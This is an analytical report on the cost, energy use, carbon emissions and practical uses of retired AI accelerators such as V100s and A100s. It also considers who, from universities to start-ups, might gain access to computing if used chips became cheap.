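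Cao and colleagues conclude that V100s can be "extremely profitable" at Together AI's token prices. But in the main 70B test, running V100s at full power would cost less than Together AI's price of $0.88 per million tokens only where electricity costs less than about $0.086 per kWh. For the 8B model, Together AI charges $0.10 per million tokens. Requests with long prompts would cost far less than that on V100s, even at full power with electricity at $0.15 per kWh. Requests with long answers would cost about $0.11 per million tokens with electricity at $0.05 per kWh, and $0.26 at $0.15.

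The study's electricity prices add a smaller uncertainty. The appendix lists $0.056 per kWh for the Chinese grid and $0.125 for Brazil, but the running costs in the tables imply about $0.04 and $0.165.

### Repairs and labour

The DumpsterCluster had 58 incidents in its year of service. Fifty needed only a reset, either of the PCIe links that connect the parts of a server (32) or of software (18). The other eight were hardware failures in five processors, two network cards and one GPU.

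Cao and colleagues divide the eight failures by 128 GPUs to get an annual device failure rate of 6.25%, but most of those failures were in other parts. Fewer than 1% of the GPUs failed, compared with about 16% of the 32 processors, and GPUs had the lowest failure rate of the parts that broke. The team had stress-tested the used GPUs first and rejected the bad ones, so a buyer who skips that step should expect more failures. They recommend buying 10% more GPUs than the work requires.

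An incident about every six days is manageable, but somebody has to be available. Suppose an engineer who costs $60 an hour spends five hours a week on the cluster. The bill over three years, with the V100s at full power, is as follows.

| Cost over three years | Electricity at $0.05 per kWh | Electricity at $0.15 per kWh |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs | $7,680 | $7,680 |
| Rest of the cluster | $14,320 | $14,320 |
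| Electricity | $60,500 | $181,600 |
| Labour | $46,800 | $46,800 |
| Total | $129,300 | $250,400 |

The GPUs make up 6% of the total cost with cheap electricity and 3% with expensive electricity, so getting V100s for free would save the owner little. Even at 60 watts per GPU and $0.05 per kWh, the GPUs would account for less than a tenth of the cost. Adding rent for the building would reduce their share further.

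Labour is less of a burden for operators who don't have to pay for it, such as hobbyists who enjoy the work or universities with students to train. The amount of labour needed grows more slowly than the number of chips, so large operators have the advantage of needing less of it per chip.

Low purchase prices help people who need computing only occasionally. A B200 that sits idle 90% of the time wastes most of a $75,000 investment, while an idle V100 wastes very little. Cao and colleagues suggest putting used GPUs where wind or solar farms produce more electricity than the grid can take, and running them on the surplus. If the V100s ran only a third of the time, the cluster's purchase cost per million tokens would rise from $0.001 to $0.003 for the main 8B test and from $0.15 to $0.46 for the 70B test. The increase for the 70B test would cancel much of the benefit of cheap electricity.

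### Energy and carbon per token

Reusing a chip avoids the emissions from making a new one, known as embodied carbon, but uses more electricity for the same work. In Cao and colleagues' results, the electricity affects emissions far more. The table gives grams of CO₂ per million tokens in the main tests.

| Model and chips | Chinese grid | Chinese wind farm |
|---|---|---|
| 8B on 128 V100s | 6.65–6.85 | 0.11–0.31 |
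| 8B on one B200 | 1.84 | 0.07 |
| 70B on 128 V100s | 985–1,015 | 17–46 |
| 70B on eight B200s | 24.6 | 0.61 |

The lower figure for the V100s treats their embodied carbon as already spent, while the higher one spreads it over five more years of use. On the Chinese grid, the V100s emit about 4 times as much as a B200 for the 8B model and about 41 times as much for the 70B model. If all the chips ran at their rated power, the ratios would be about 11 and 118.

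Making a V100 emits only about 14 kilograms of carbon, by the study's estimate. Running one on the Chinese grid would emit as much in two weeks, even at 60 watts. Better estimates of manufacturing emissions are therefore unlikely to justify running V100s on a coal-heavy grid.

For the 8B model, clean electricity cuts emissions more than new chips do. V100s at a wind farm emit far less than a B200 on the Chinese grid. For the 70B model, the comparison depends on how one counts the V100s' embodied carbon. But B200s could also run on the wind farm's electricity and would generate many more tokens with it, so old chips make the best environmental sense where the clean electricity would otherwise be wasted.

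### When old chips use less energy

Other studies report better results for old chips, mostly because they test smaller models. *GreenLLM* (2024) found that V100s and T4s tended to use less energy per token than A100s on models with 300 million and 1 billion parameters. Models that small may leave much of an A100 idle, wasting some of the extra power it draws. The older GPUs also met similar response-time targets at many request rates.

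*GreenLLM* proposes using old and new GPUs together, with the old ones handling only some phases of the work. For example, a new GPU can process the prompt and an older one can produce the answer. The new GPU must then send its intermediate results to the old one, which can take a long time over a slow link. Using a small model instead of a large one for simple tasks avoids that problem and saves energy, if the small model is good enough.

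*Towards Sustainable Large Language Model Serving* (2025) found that using T4s strategically could reduce total emissions, because a longer working life spreads their embodied carbon over more tokens.

How an operator accounts for embodied carbon can change which chip looks greener. The usual method assigns an equal amount to each year of a server's life. Ji, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Environmental Sustainability in Data Centers via Carbon Depreciation Models*, propose assigning more to the early years. They compared a V100 server in its fourth year with a new A10G server, both running an image-recognition model. With equal yearly amounts, the new server appeared to emit less per image. With their steepest schedule, the new server's embodied carbon was 64 grams per million images, against 2.2 for the V100 server, which made the old server look greener.

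Changing the accounts can lead to better decisions, even though it does not itself reduce emissions. The emissions from making the V100 have already happened, but an operator can avoid those from making the A10G by not buying it. Ji and colleagues estimate that assigning work this way would cut emissions by 28 to 57%, depending on how long servers last.

Their example favours old hardware because the V100 server was busy only 17% of the time, the two kinds of GPU had similar power ratings, and the electricity produced about a third as much CO₂ per kWh as Cao and colleagues assume for the Chinese grid. If the server is busy, the model is large or the new chip is much more efficient, emissions from the extra electricity can soon exceed those saved by not manufacturing new hardware.

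## What retired accelerators could train and run

Simple arithmetic gives a rough idea of what a batch of old chips could do. Training depends mainly on the total number of FLOP, while inference depends first on whether the model fits in memory.

### How long a training run would take

The length of a training run is

days = C / (n · F · u · 86,400).

C is the total FLOP the run needs, n is the number of chips, and F is each chip's peak speed in FLOP per second. Utilisation, u, here means the share of that peak speed that is used to train the model. There are 86,400 seconds in a day.

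An A100 can do 312 trillion FLOP per second at peak. At 40% utilisation, a reasonable assumption for a well-run cluster, the 9,600 A100s listed on eBay would together do about 1.0 × 10²³ FLOP a day. A training run of 10²⁵ FLOP would take them about 97 days, and one of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP would take about 193 days.

The table applies the formula to OpenAI's models for those A100s and for the DumpsterCluster's 128 V100s. The GPT-6 Astra estimate comes from Our World in Data, which publishes Epoch AI's figures. The other estimates come from Bhatia (2026), *Quanti calcoli servono per far funzionare l’intelligenza artificiale*.

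| Model | Estimated training FLOP | 128 V100s | 9,600 A100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 (2018) | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 47 minutes | 15 seconds |
| GPT-2 (2019) | 5 × 10²¹ | 9 days | 70 minutes |
| GPT-3.5 (2022) | 2.6 × 10²⁴ | 13 years | 25 days |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 104 years | 203 days |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | 9.4 × 10²⁶ | 4,700 years | 25 years |

OpenAI took 90 to 100 days to train GPT-4, according to *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025). The eBay machine would take about twice as long. By December 2025, Microsoft's Fairwater data centre in Atlanta could do 23 training runs of that size a month.

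According to Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, Epoch AI's "confident" estimates of training compute could be off by a factor of 3 in either direction, and its "speculative" ones by a factor of 31. Even if the Astra figure is three times too high, the eBay machine would still need about eight years.

A run that long would make little sense, because a developer could start later with better chips and methods and still finish sooner. Epoch AI sees economic reasons to keep training runs under about nine months. In that time, the eBay machine could do about 2.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, enough to train GPT-4 but not xAI's Grok-3. In February 2025, Grok-3 became the first model that Epoch AI estimates took more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Epoch AI's trend implies about 30 models above that level by the start of 2027.

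### Training a leading open-weight model

Most leading open-weight models use a "mixture of experts" design, in which each token uses only a small part of the model's parameters, called the *active* parameters. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active, according to Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Large Open Source AI Models (>150B)*.

Training takes about six FLOP per active parameter per token. Two of these, a multiplication and an addition, go into the prediction, and about four go into working out how to correct the weights. The next table assumes that each developer used 30 trillion tokens. The real counts may be quite different, and doubling the tokens doubles the training time.

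| Model | Active parameters | Training FLOP | 9,600 A100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 16 billion | 2.9 × 10²⁴ | 28 days |
| GLM-5.3 | 40 billion | 7.2 × 10²⁴ | 70 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 104 billion | 1.9 × 10²⁵ | 181 days |

So a single retired supercomputer might be able to do the arithmetic for the main training run of a leading open-weight model. This result is much more favourable to used chips than the comparison with Astra. It also fits Epoch AI's finding that some designs from the V100 onwards were still training "notable" models, a broader group than the ten largest, up to 6.5 years after release.

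The times in the table are too short, though. They leave out reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model practises tasks and learns from the results. Mixture-of-experts models also tend to have lower utilisation, because tokens have to travel to whichever chips hold their experts.

Developers also run many experiments before the main training run. In theory, a company that copies the leaders needs fewer experiments. Epoch AI compared the final training runs of the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai with their total research computing, and found that MiniMax fitted this theory and Z.ai did not. With so few companies to compare, it is still unclear whether the theory holds.

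### Electricity, faults and slow links

The 9,600 A100s draw 3.8 megawatts at their rated 400 watts each. If servers, networking and cooling add 70%, the proportion SemiAnalysis gives for the B200, the total is 6.5 megawatts. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP would then use about 15,000 megawatt-hours, which would cost $0.8 million at $0.05 per kWh and $2.3 million at $0.15. Even the higher figure is only about 4% of the $59.7 million asking price.

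Higher electricity bills would eventually cancel out the savings from buying the used A100s at the asking price. About 1,330 new B200s have the same peak 16-bit speed as the 9,600 A100s. In eight-chip servers at $450,000 each, the B200s would cost $75 million, before networking, and draw about 2.3 megawatts. The electricity they save would make up the difference in price in about three years at $0.15 per kWh, or eight years at $0.05. Used A100s would be a much better buy at $1,900 each, the price loose ones fetched on eBay in March 2026. At that price, 9,600 would cost $18 million.

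After each fault that halts a run, the run restarts from the last saved copy of the model and repeats the work done since. A run on 9,600 A100s would stop about six times a day at the failure rate of the B200 cluster in South Korea, and about twelve times a day at the DumpsterCluster's rate. If each stop delayed the run by half an hour, the 97-day run would take 110 days at the lower rate and 129 at the higher.

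Slow links lower utilisation, because chips wait for one another's results. An A100 has fast links to the other chips in its server, but traffic between servers goes over a slower network. A buyer who reassembles the machine with a cheaper network might get 25% utilisation instead of 40%, which would stretch the 97 days to 155 even without faults.

### Chips in different places

Used chips will often end up in many small groups, so training on them may have to be spread across several sites. Large companies can already train this way. Google trained Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across several clusters, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*. But those companies could pay for fast connections between their sites, so their success is weak evidence that hobbyists or universities could do the same over the ordinary internet.

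Training one model across several sites is difficult because of the amount of data they must exchange. In the simplest method, each site holds a full copy of the model and trains on different text, and the sites combine their corrections to the weights after every step. For a model with 70 billion parameters, the corrections take up 140 GB at 16 bits each. Sending them takes 11 seconds over a 100-gigabit connection and 19 minutes over a one-gigabit connection, while the calculation for each step might take only ten seconds.

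Sites can reduce the traffic by training separately for a long time before they combine their results. If they combined them every 500 steps, they would calculate for 83 minutes between exchanges, and a 19-minute transfer would lengthen the run by about 22%. Compressing each correction to 4 bits would cut that to about 6%. But the sites' copies of the model drift apart between exchanges, so the same amount of calculation may produce a worse model.

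Each site still needs enough memory for a full copy of the model. Training usually takes about 16 bytes per parameter, which holds the weight, its correction and the running averages that steady the updates. For 70 billion parameters that comes to 1,120 GB, or at least 28 A100s with 40 GB each, at every site. A university with four or five old servers could take part, but not a hobbyist with one chip.

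Mixing generations can also leave the faster chips idle. If a V100 and an A100 get equal shares of the work, the A100 finishes in 40% of the time the V100 takes, then has to wait. The operator can give the V100 a smaller share, but then has to balance the work by memory as well as speed, and find a number format that both chips support.

Inference is easier to spread across sites, because separate copies of a model don't need to communicate. The chips that share one copy still have to be close together. Even the light traffic between GPUs in Cao and colleagues' pipeline is 25 times what a one-gigabit connection can carry. Reinforcement learning is somewhere in between, because most of its chips only generate practice attempts and could be elsewhere if they periodically received updated weights.

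### How many chips a model needs

The memory needed to run a model is

memory = (parameters × bytes per parameter) + working memory.

Working memory includes the KV cache, which stores intermediate results for each conversation, and space for software. For a model stored at 4 bits, Epoch AI uses 0.54 bytes per parameter rather than 0.5, because the format needs a little extra data. It allows 6.6 gibibytes for a conversation of 8,000 tokens and 2 gibibytes for software. (A gibibyte is about 7% larger than a gigabyte.) By this rule, a 16 GB V100 can run a model with up to about 12 billion parameters, a 40 GB A100 about 57 billion, and an 80 GB A100 or H100 about 130 billion.

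Larger models need several chips. The table is for models from late 2026, stored at 4 bits per weight, with a fifth of each chip's memory reserved for working data. LLaDA2.2-mini and K2-Horizon appear in Interconnects' *Artifacts Hub*, an index of open-weight models.

| Model | Parameters | Weights | 16 GB V100s | 40 GB A100s | 80 GB H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA2.2-mini | 16 billion | 9 GB | 1 | 1 | 1 |
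| K2-Horizon | 375 billion | 203 GB | 16 | 7 | 4 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 552 billion | 298 GB | 24 | 10 | 5 |
| GLM-5.3 | 753 billion | 407 GB | 32 | 13 | 7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion | 1,512 GB | 119 | 48 | 24 |

Kimi K3.1 Pro would just fit in the DumpsterCluster's memory. The cluster's 119 V100s would cost about $7,100 at March 2026 prices, and 24 used H100s would cost about $444,000. A used V100 cost about $4 per gigabyte of memory, a used 40 GB A100 $48 and a used H100 $231.

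Mixture-of-experts models suit old chips in one respect, since these models need a lot of memory but relatively little arithmetic for each token. Someone would still have to write the software for V100s, as Cao and colleagues did for much simpler models.

### How fast the models would run

When one person uses a model, the chips must read all the active weights for each token. If the chips hold successive layers and work in turn, as in the DumpsterCluster, the memory bandwidth of a single chip limits the speed. Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 56 GB of active weights at 4 bits, and a V100 reads 900 GB per second, so it can generate at most 16 tokens per second.

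| Model | V100s | 40 GB A100s | H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 104 | 180 | 388 |
| K2-Horizon | 72 | 125 | 270 |
| GLM-5.3 | 42 | 72 | 155 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 16 | 28 | 60 |

These are upper limits in tokens per second, and real speeds will be lower. A model with 16 billion parameters, all active, has the same limits as DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. A server with eight H100s can split each layer across its chips, so it could in principle reach up to eight times the speeds in the last column.

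New chips have a larger advantage when serving many users at once. In Cao and colleagues' tests with long prompts, a B200 produced 36 times as many tokens as a V100 on the 8B model and 392 times as many on the 70B model, although its peak arithmetic speed is only 18 times higher. The 392-fold figure is probably too high, because the V100s' result on the 70B model is doubtful. But Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) also write in *The Epoch Brief* that inference can improve much more than FLOP per second suggests. In November 2026, Epoch AI published an index that also counts memory and the links between chips (*Our latest work*).

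Mixture-of-experts models also lose some of their advantage when they serve many users at once. Different users' tokens use different experts, so as batches grow, the chips soon have to read most of the model for each one.

### Reasoning models and agents

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, often at length. Epoch AI found that their average output was growing fivefold a year, compared with 2.2-fold for other models, and that some averaged 20,000 tokens.

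At the limits above, Kimi K3.1 Pro would take 21 minutes to write 20,000 tokens on V100s and under six minutes on H100s working in turn. H100s that split every layer could in principle do it in 42 seconds. Long outputs also use more memory. Epoch AI estimates that the KV cache grows from 6.6 to 15 gibibytes for a 20,000-token output, though operators can shrink it.

Slow chips are more of a problem for agents, models that carry out tasks in many steps, because each step has to wait for the one before. In simulations of computer-use tasks, GPT-6 Astra took roughly 40 minutes per task and its predecessor about 75, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. If generating text took most of those 40 minutes, chips a tenth as fast would stretch the task to more than six hours. OpenAI sells a mode that is up to twice as fast at twice the price, so it evidently expects some customers to pay well for speed.

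Slow chips can still run agents that work overnight, and agents raise demand for computing of every kind. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at customer prices, was recently doubling about every month. When fast chips are fully booked, some of the agents' work can go to slow ones.

### Four activities, four kinds of hardware

"Using AI chips" covers activities with very different needs.

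| Activity | Hardware needed | Main difficulty with old chips |
|---|---|---|
| Running a small model | One chip | Memory size |
| Fine-tuning a small model | One to ten chips | Memory size and software |
| Serving a large model to many users | Dozens of chips or more, with fast links | Speed and waiting times |
| Training a large model from scratch | Thousands of chips, usually in one place | Arithmetic, faults, links and power |

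*Running a small model* is within reach of anyone who can power and cool a single V100.

*Fine-tuning* means training an existing model a little further on new text, for example to improve its knowledge of a specialised field. Adjusting every weight of an 8B model takes 128 GB of memory at 16 bytes per parameter, plus some working memory, so it needs about ten V100s or two 80 GB A100s. Training a small add-on and leaving the original weights unchanged takes less memory, and can fit on one V100 if the original weights are stored at 4 bits each.

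Fine-tuning all the weights of an 8B model on 100 million tokens, roughly a thousand books, takes about 4.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. At 40% utilisation, that is equivalent to 27 hours on one V100 or 11 hours on one A100. Fine-tuning is one of the best uses for old chips because it needs little hardware and the result doesn't have to arrive quickly.

*Serving a large model to many users* requires memory for every conversation as well as for the weights. At 6.6 gibibytes each, a hundred conversations fill about 710 GB, the memory of 45 V100s or 9 H100s. Newer models often need less memory per conversation, but longer answers increase it. Speed is also a problem, even for small models. Running an 8B model on requests from real chatbot conversations, Cao and colleagues' 128 V100s produced 21,500 tokens per second, while a single B200 produced 44,000.

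*Training a large model from scratch* takes the most computation. The eBay machine has enough computing power for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, just above Epoch AI's estimate for the 70B version of Llama 3. The DumpsterCluster would need 50 years for the same run.

### What a gaming card can do

Someone who wants to run a model at home can use a gaming card instead of a retired accelerator. Epoch AI measured how long the best open-weight models that fit on one high-end gaming card took to match the scores of the leading models of any size. The cards were Nvidia's RTX 4090 and its successor, the RTX 5090, which by Epoch AI's memory rule hold about 27 billion and 40 billion parameters respectively. Epoch AI fitted a straight line to each group's best scores over time, using data up to August 2025, and averaged the distance between the lines.

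| Measure | Average lag |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index (a combination of tests) | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning in many subjects) | 7.3 months |
| GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions) | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena (users' preferences between answers) | 12.4 months |

For example, OpenAI's o1 scored 75% on GPQA-Diamond in December 2024. The following July, LG's EXAONE 4.0, with 32 billion parameters, scored 74%.

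The real lag may be longer, because Epoch AI warns that developers of small models are more likely to optimise them for particular tests, and the longest of the four lags is the one based on users' preferences. The memory rule also assumes short conversations. A long reasoning output with a 15-gibibyte cache lowers the RTX 5090's limit from about 40 billion parameters to 25 billion.

The largest open-weight models are closer to the frontier. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the leading closed models on 3 December 2026, and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the gap at about 4.4 months, measured by the length of the tasks that models can complete. The gap in test scores has narrowed. In April 2026 the best open-weight model scored 54 on Artificial Analysis' index and the best closed one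 scored 60, compared with 22 and 35 a year earlier (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The top three open-weight models in April all had more than a trillion parameters, far too many to run on a gaming card.

If both measurements still hold, a person who moves from one gaming card to enough accelerators to run the best open-weight model gains between two and nine months of model progress. Mozilla estimates that the length of tasks closed models can complete doubles every 5.5 months. At that rate, it increases about threefold in nine months.

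Someone who wants a single chip at home is usually better off buying a gaming card than a used A100. Epoch AI gave the price of an RTX 5090 as under $2,500, not much more than a used 40 GB A100 cost in March 2026, and the RTX 5090 fits an ordinary PC. The A100 has 8 GB more memory but needs a special server board. A100s have the advantage when someone links dozens of them to run a model too large for any gaming card.

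## Who would gain access

Access to AI can mean being able to *use*, *control* or *train* a model. Users send requests to a model that someone else runs. People with control run a model on chips they own or rent, so they can alter it, keep their data private and go on using it after its developer withdraws it. Training means making a new model from scratch.

Paying a provider to run a model is already cheap, and used chips would make it only slightly cheaper. Based on the tests in *DumpsterCluster*, the chip cost of running a 70-billion-parameter model on used A100s is about $0.06 per million tokens, while Together AI charges $0.88. If A100s halved in price and the provider passed on the whole saving, a customer who used a million tokens a day would save about $10 a year.

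People can also get control of a chip by renting one by the hour. At November 2026's median posted rent of $1.94 an hour for an A100, fine-tuning an 8B model on a thousand books' worth of text costs about $21, and few people would buy a chip for that. But a year of continuous rental costs about $17,000, nine times the March price of a used 40 GB A100. Cheap used chips therefore matter most to people who have steady work for a chip and somewhere to run it.

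*$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) estimates from timed training steps that Pythia-1B, a research model with a billion parameters, takes 18 days to train on four A100s. Renting the chips for that long would cost about $3,400. A much larger training run, of 10²⁵ FLOP, would cost about $43 million at the same rent. Even if someone gave a university 9,600 A100s for a run of that size, the university would still need 6.5 megawatts of power and people to run the chips.

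### Cheaper for everyone, or only for some

Pilz, Heim and Brown model what happens when computing gets cheaper in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. A developer who invests *i* dollars gets a model with performance

p = f_a(f_h(i)).

Here f_h converts dollars into FLOP and f_a converts FLOP into performance. Cheaper chips improve f_h, and better algorithms improve f_a. Either improvement increases the performance a given budget can buy (the performance effect) and lowers the cost of reaching a given level of performance (the access effect). For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

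The market for used chips differs from this model because only some buyers want them. Suppose a university has $1 million to spend on training, a start-up has $10 million and a leading developer has $1 billion. Each $1 million buys 5 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly what it would buy on rented H100s in late 2026. The university and the start-up use old chips, and the leading developer uses new ones.

| Change | University | Start-up | Leading developer | Developer's lead over start-up |
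|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 × 10²³ | 5 × 10²⁴ | 5 × 10²⁶ | 100-fold |
| All computing halves in price | 10²⁴ | 10²⁵ | 10²⁷ | 100-fold |
| Only computing on old chips halves in price | 10²⁴ | 10²⁵ | 5 × 10²⁶ | 50-fold |
| The same, but the developer uses old chips for other work | 10²⁴ | 10²⁵ | 7.5 × 10²⁶ | 75-fold |
| Old chips halve in price, but their running costs stay the same | 6.7 × 10²³ | 6.7 × 10²⁴ | 5 × 10²⁶ | 75-fold |

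If all computing halves in price, the start-up can afford a run of 10²⁵ FLOP for the first time, but the leading developer stays 100 times ahead. If only old chips get cheaper, the university and the start-up get more performance for the same money (the performance effect), but the leading developer does not, and its lead shrinks to 50-fold.

That result could easily change. In the fourth row, the developer, which also spends $1 billion on experiments and inference, moves this work to old chips and spends the half it saves on training. It would also bid against the start-up for the old chips, which could push their price back up. The last row assumes that buying the chips makes up half the cost of computing on them, so halving their price lowers the total by only a quarter, and the start-up can't afford the run of 10²⁵ FLOP.

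Pilz, Heim and Brown cite an estimate that the largest investors double their spending on training every two years. At that pace, within two years the leading developer would restore its 100-fold lead over a start-up whose budget stayed fixed.

A lead in computing power matters less for tasks with a performance ceiling. Software has read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so more computation adds almost nothing. Old chips are most useful for tasks like this.

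In their basic model, Pilz, Heim and Brown also assume that people can use only the AI models they train themselves. They later drop this assumption, because developers sell access to their models and sometimes release the weights. Releasing the weights gives everyone a model that only a large investor could have trained. Cheap chips then help people run and alter it, which is much more realistic for most of them than training a rival.

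### Start-ups and neoclouds

The best evidence about who wants used accelerators comes from Compute Exchange, which receives requests for hundreds to tens of thousands of GPUs. The requests come from AI start-ups, cloud providers and other businesses, according to SiliconANGLE. At March's price of $18,500 for a used H100, 200 would cost $3.7 million and 10,000 would cost $185 million.

This evidence is limited because a request may not lead to a purchase, and the company benefits from making demand look strong. A marketplace that arranges freight for each deal also attracts large buyers, while people who want one card go to eBay.

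Large buyers have an advantage however the chips are sold. A neocloud can find customers for a chip at most hours of the day, so it can afford to pay more than a university department that would leave the chip idle every weekend. The department may still benefit if the neocloud's purchase lowers the price of renting chips.

### Universities

Universities are the most plausible small buyers. Khandelwal and colleagues surveyed 50 academic AI researchers at 35 institutions in April 2024. A typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time, and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. The sample is small and may overrepresent people frustrated by a lack of GPUs, because the survey spread by word of mouth and social media.

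The researchers cited cost as a reason to own hardware. A server with eight 80 GB A100s cost less than $200,000, while reserving an equivalent one from Amazon for five years cost about $650,000. Over five years, that works out to about $0.57 per GPU-hour for the purchased server and $1.86 for the reserved one, although the purchase figure excludes electricity and staff.

Used chips strengthen the case for buying rather than renting. An 80 GB A100 cost $19,000 in 2024, and a used one, probably the same version, cost $5,800 in March 2026. Eight used ones would cost $46,400, as much as renting eight A100s for about four months at November's rates, though the buyer would still need the rest of the server.

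But a lack of chips is only one of the things holding academics back. Of those surveyed, 41% said their institution's cluster could not run a job across several servers, and more chips would not connect those servers. More chips would shorten the wait for a GPU, which was two or three days for some.

Access is also uneven among researchers. In *Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research* (2023), 229 people who work on language processing reported how many GPUs they could use. Fifteen of them had 86% of the total of about 11,200, and most of the others had fewer than eight each. The 9,600 A100s listed on eBay would nearly have doubled the group's total, so one retired supercomputer could help academics a lot if it went to those with the fewest chips.

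Public programmes show how hard that is to arrange, because even free computing goes mostly to institutions with staff who know how to apply for it and use it. The most research-intensive American universities accounted for 71% of the users of national computing resources between 2014 and 2023, and about three-quarters of the computing time. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) reports that the pilot of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, which gives researchers computing time, supported about 900 research teams and educators in two and a half years. In September 2026 the National Science Foundation awarded $35 million for a centre to run the pilot's permanent successor.

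It is less clear how much more science the extra chips would produce. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 6,517 papers and found that those with more computing tended to get more citations, but that may be because well-funded groups have both more GPUs and better-known authors. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) bases the conclusion in its title on papers from leading language-processing conferences.

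### Passing on retired supercomputers

Laboratories have given old supercomputers to researchers for years. In 2017 Los Alamos National Laboratory donated one with more than 500 servers to the University of New Mexico, where it was about 20% more powerful than any other system the university still had, insideHPC (2017) reported.

The largest such effort is in Africa. When the Texas Advanced Computing Center retired its Ranger supercomputer, it sent racks to universities there in late 2013 and early 2014. Ranger was easy to divide because any rack could work as a separate machine (HPCwire, 2014). South Africa's Centre for High Performance Computing turned this effort into the HPC Ecosystems Project. By 2018, the project had installed 11 Ranger systems and four from other sources, according to Johnston et al. (2024).

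These machines mostly contained ordinary processors. The nearest precedent for AI chips is Stampede, a later Texas machine whose racks also held Intel's Xeon Phi coprocessors, which accelerate scientific calculations. In April 2023 the HPC Ecosystems Project hoped to offer several of its racks to South African institutions through competitive bids.

The A100s on eBay would suit this kind of programme. Each rack has 32 GPUs, enough to fine-tune medium-sized models or serve a campus, and would draw about 22 kilowatts, including cooling.

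### Power, staff and customs

One of those A100 racks would use about $9,500 of electricity a year at $0.05 per kWh and $28,600 at $0.15. Its GPUs would cost $60,800 at $1,900 each, so at the higher rate the electricity would cost more than the GPUs in just over two years. A university with its own cheap power could run the rack for years, while one that pays high rates or has frequent power cuts might do better to rent.

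Staff may matter more than electricity. Sol Plaatje University in South Africa was only starting to take on research projects for its Ranger cluster in 2026, more than twelve years after the first racks reached Africa. The HPC Ecosystems Project (2026) credits the cluster's revival to skill and ingenuity. The project trains administrators and maintains a standard set of software so universities don't each have to solve the same problems alone. Without that help, many donated machines would probably have stayed switched off.

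Approval requirements can also keep equipment from the people who need it. *Bangladesh AI Readiness* (2026) reports interviews with students, teachers and developers in Bangladesh, some of whom had studied AI almost entirely as mathematics because they had no machine to run models on. Public universities needed administrators and national funding bodies to approve purchases, while private ones could buy hardware with their own money. Public universities may therefore still have to wait for permission when lower prices are already helping private ones.

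Even a modest batch of old accelerators would be a large addition where public computing is scarce. South Africa's national supercomputer does about one petaFLOP (10¹⁵ FLOP) per second, and *Overview of the HPC landscape in Africa* (Johnston, 2026) lists it, with a caveat, as the continent's largest. The speed of scientific computers is usually measured in 64-bit arithmetic, and Nvidia's specifications give 9.7 TFLOP/s for an A100 on that measure. About 100 A100s, costing $196,000 at the March price, would match the national machine's speed on paper.

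Exporting the chips is another obstacle. Since January 2025 the Basel Convention, a treaty on international shipments of waste, has required exporters of any electronic waste to get the importing country's consent first. Working equipment that someone will use again is not waste, but the exporter may have to prove that it works. The European Union, for example, asks for test records, an invoice and protective packaging, and officials can treat equipment sent without them as an illegal waste shipment.

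Loose SXM modules could easily fail such a check, because testing them requires a matching server. Dead cards included for spare parts could hold up a whole shipment. The United States has not joined the convention, and members generally can't accept electronic waste from non-members without a separate agreement. An American donor who can't document that the chips work may therefore find it easier to scrap them.

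### What a crash would leave behind

Cory Doctorow expects GPUs to be cheap after an AI crash. In a December 2025 speech, published on Pluralistic as *The Reverse Centaur’s Guide to Criticizing AI*, he named effects artists and climate scientists among those who would benefit.

He is probably right about climate scientists, whose models often need 64-bit arithmetic. Nvidia has cut 64-bit performance in some of its newest chips. The B300 does little more than 1 TFLOP/s at 64 bits, far less than an A100. Effects artists would gain less, because A100s and H100s have neither display outputs nor the ray-tracing units that speed up rendering on gaming cards.

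A precedent from the dot-com crash supports Doctorow's hopes. In *What Kind of Bubble is AI?*, Doctorow (2023) recalls meeting a start-up founder in San Francisco in 2001 who was selling servers for $250 each, or $1,000 a rack. But a small business could plug one of those servers into an ordinary socket, whereas a server with eight A100s needs several kilowatts.

Doctorow also wrote on Pluralistic in October 2025 that GPUs last two to three years, or "just 54 days" when companies run them really hard. If true, these claims would undermine the case for salvage. The 54 days appear to come from Meta's count of interruptions, rather than dead chips, while it trained Llama 3. The long service of the GPUs at Jean Zay and on Summit suggests that plenty of chips would survive to be salvaged.

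The other claim, from 2023, is that electricity would make the largest models very expensive to run even on servers bought for almost nothing. That is true of V100s, which at full power and $0.15 per kWh use more than a dollar's worth of electricity per million tokens on a 70B model. A100s use about two cents' worth for the same work. The largest models need more, but A100s from a bankrupt company could still run many useful models cheaply.

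Critics of the salvage idea usually start by contrasting chips with fibre. Ben Thompson, in Stratechery's *The Benefits of Bubbles*, argues that chips break down or become outdated too soon to remain useful as cheap assets after their owners have written them off. Bowley, in *After the AI boom*, gives them one to three years, and Bryant (2025), in *AI Bubble Is Ignoring Michael Burry’s Fears*, perhaps five.

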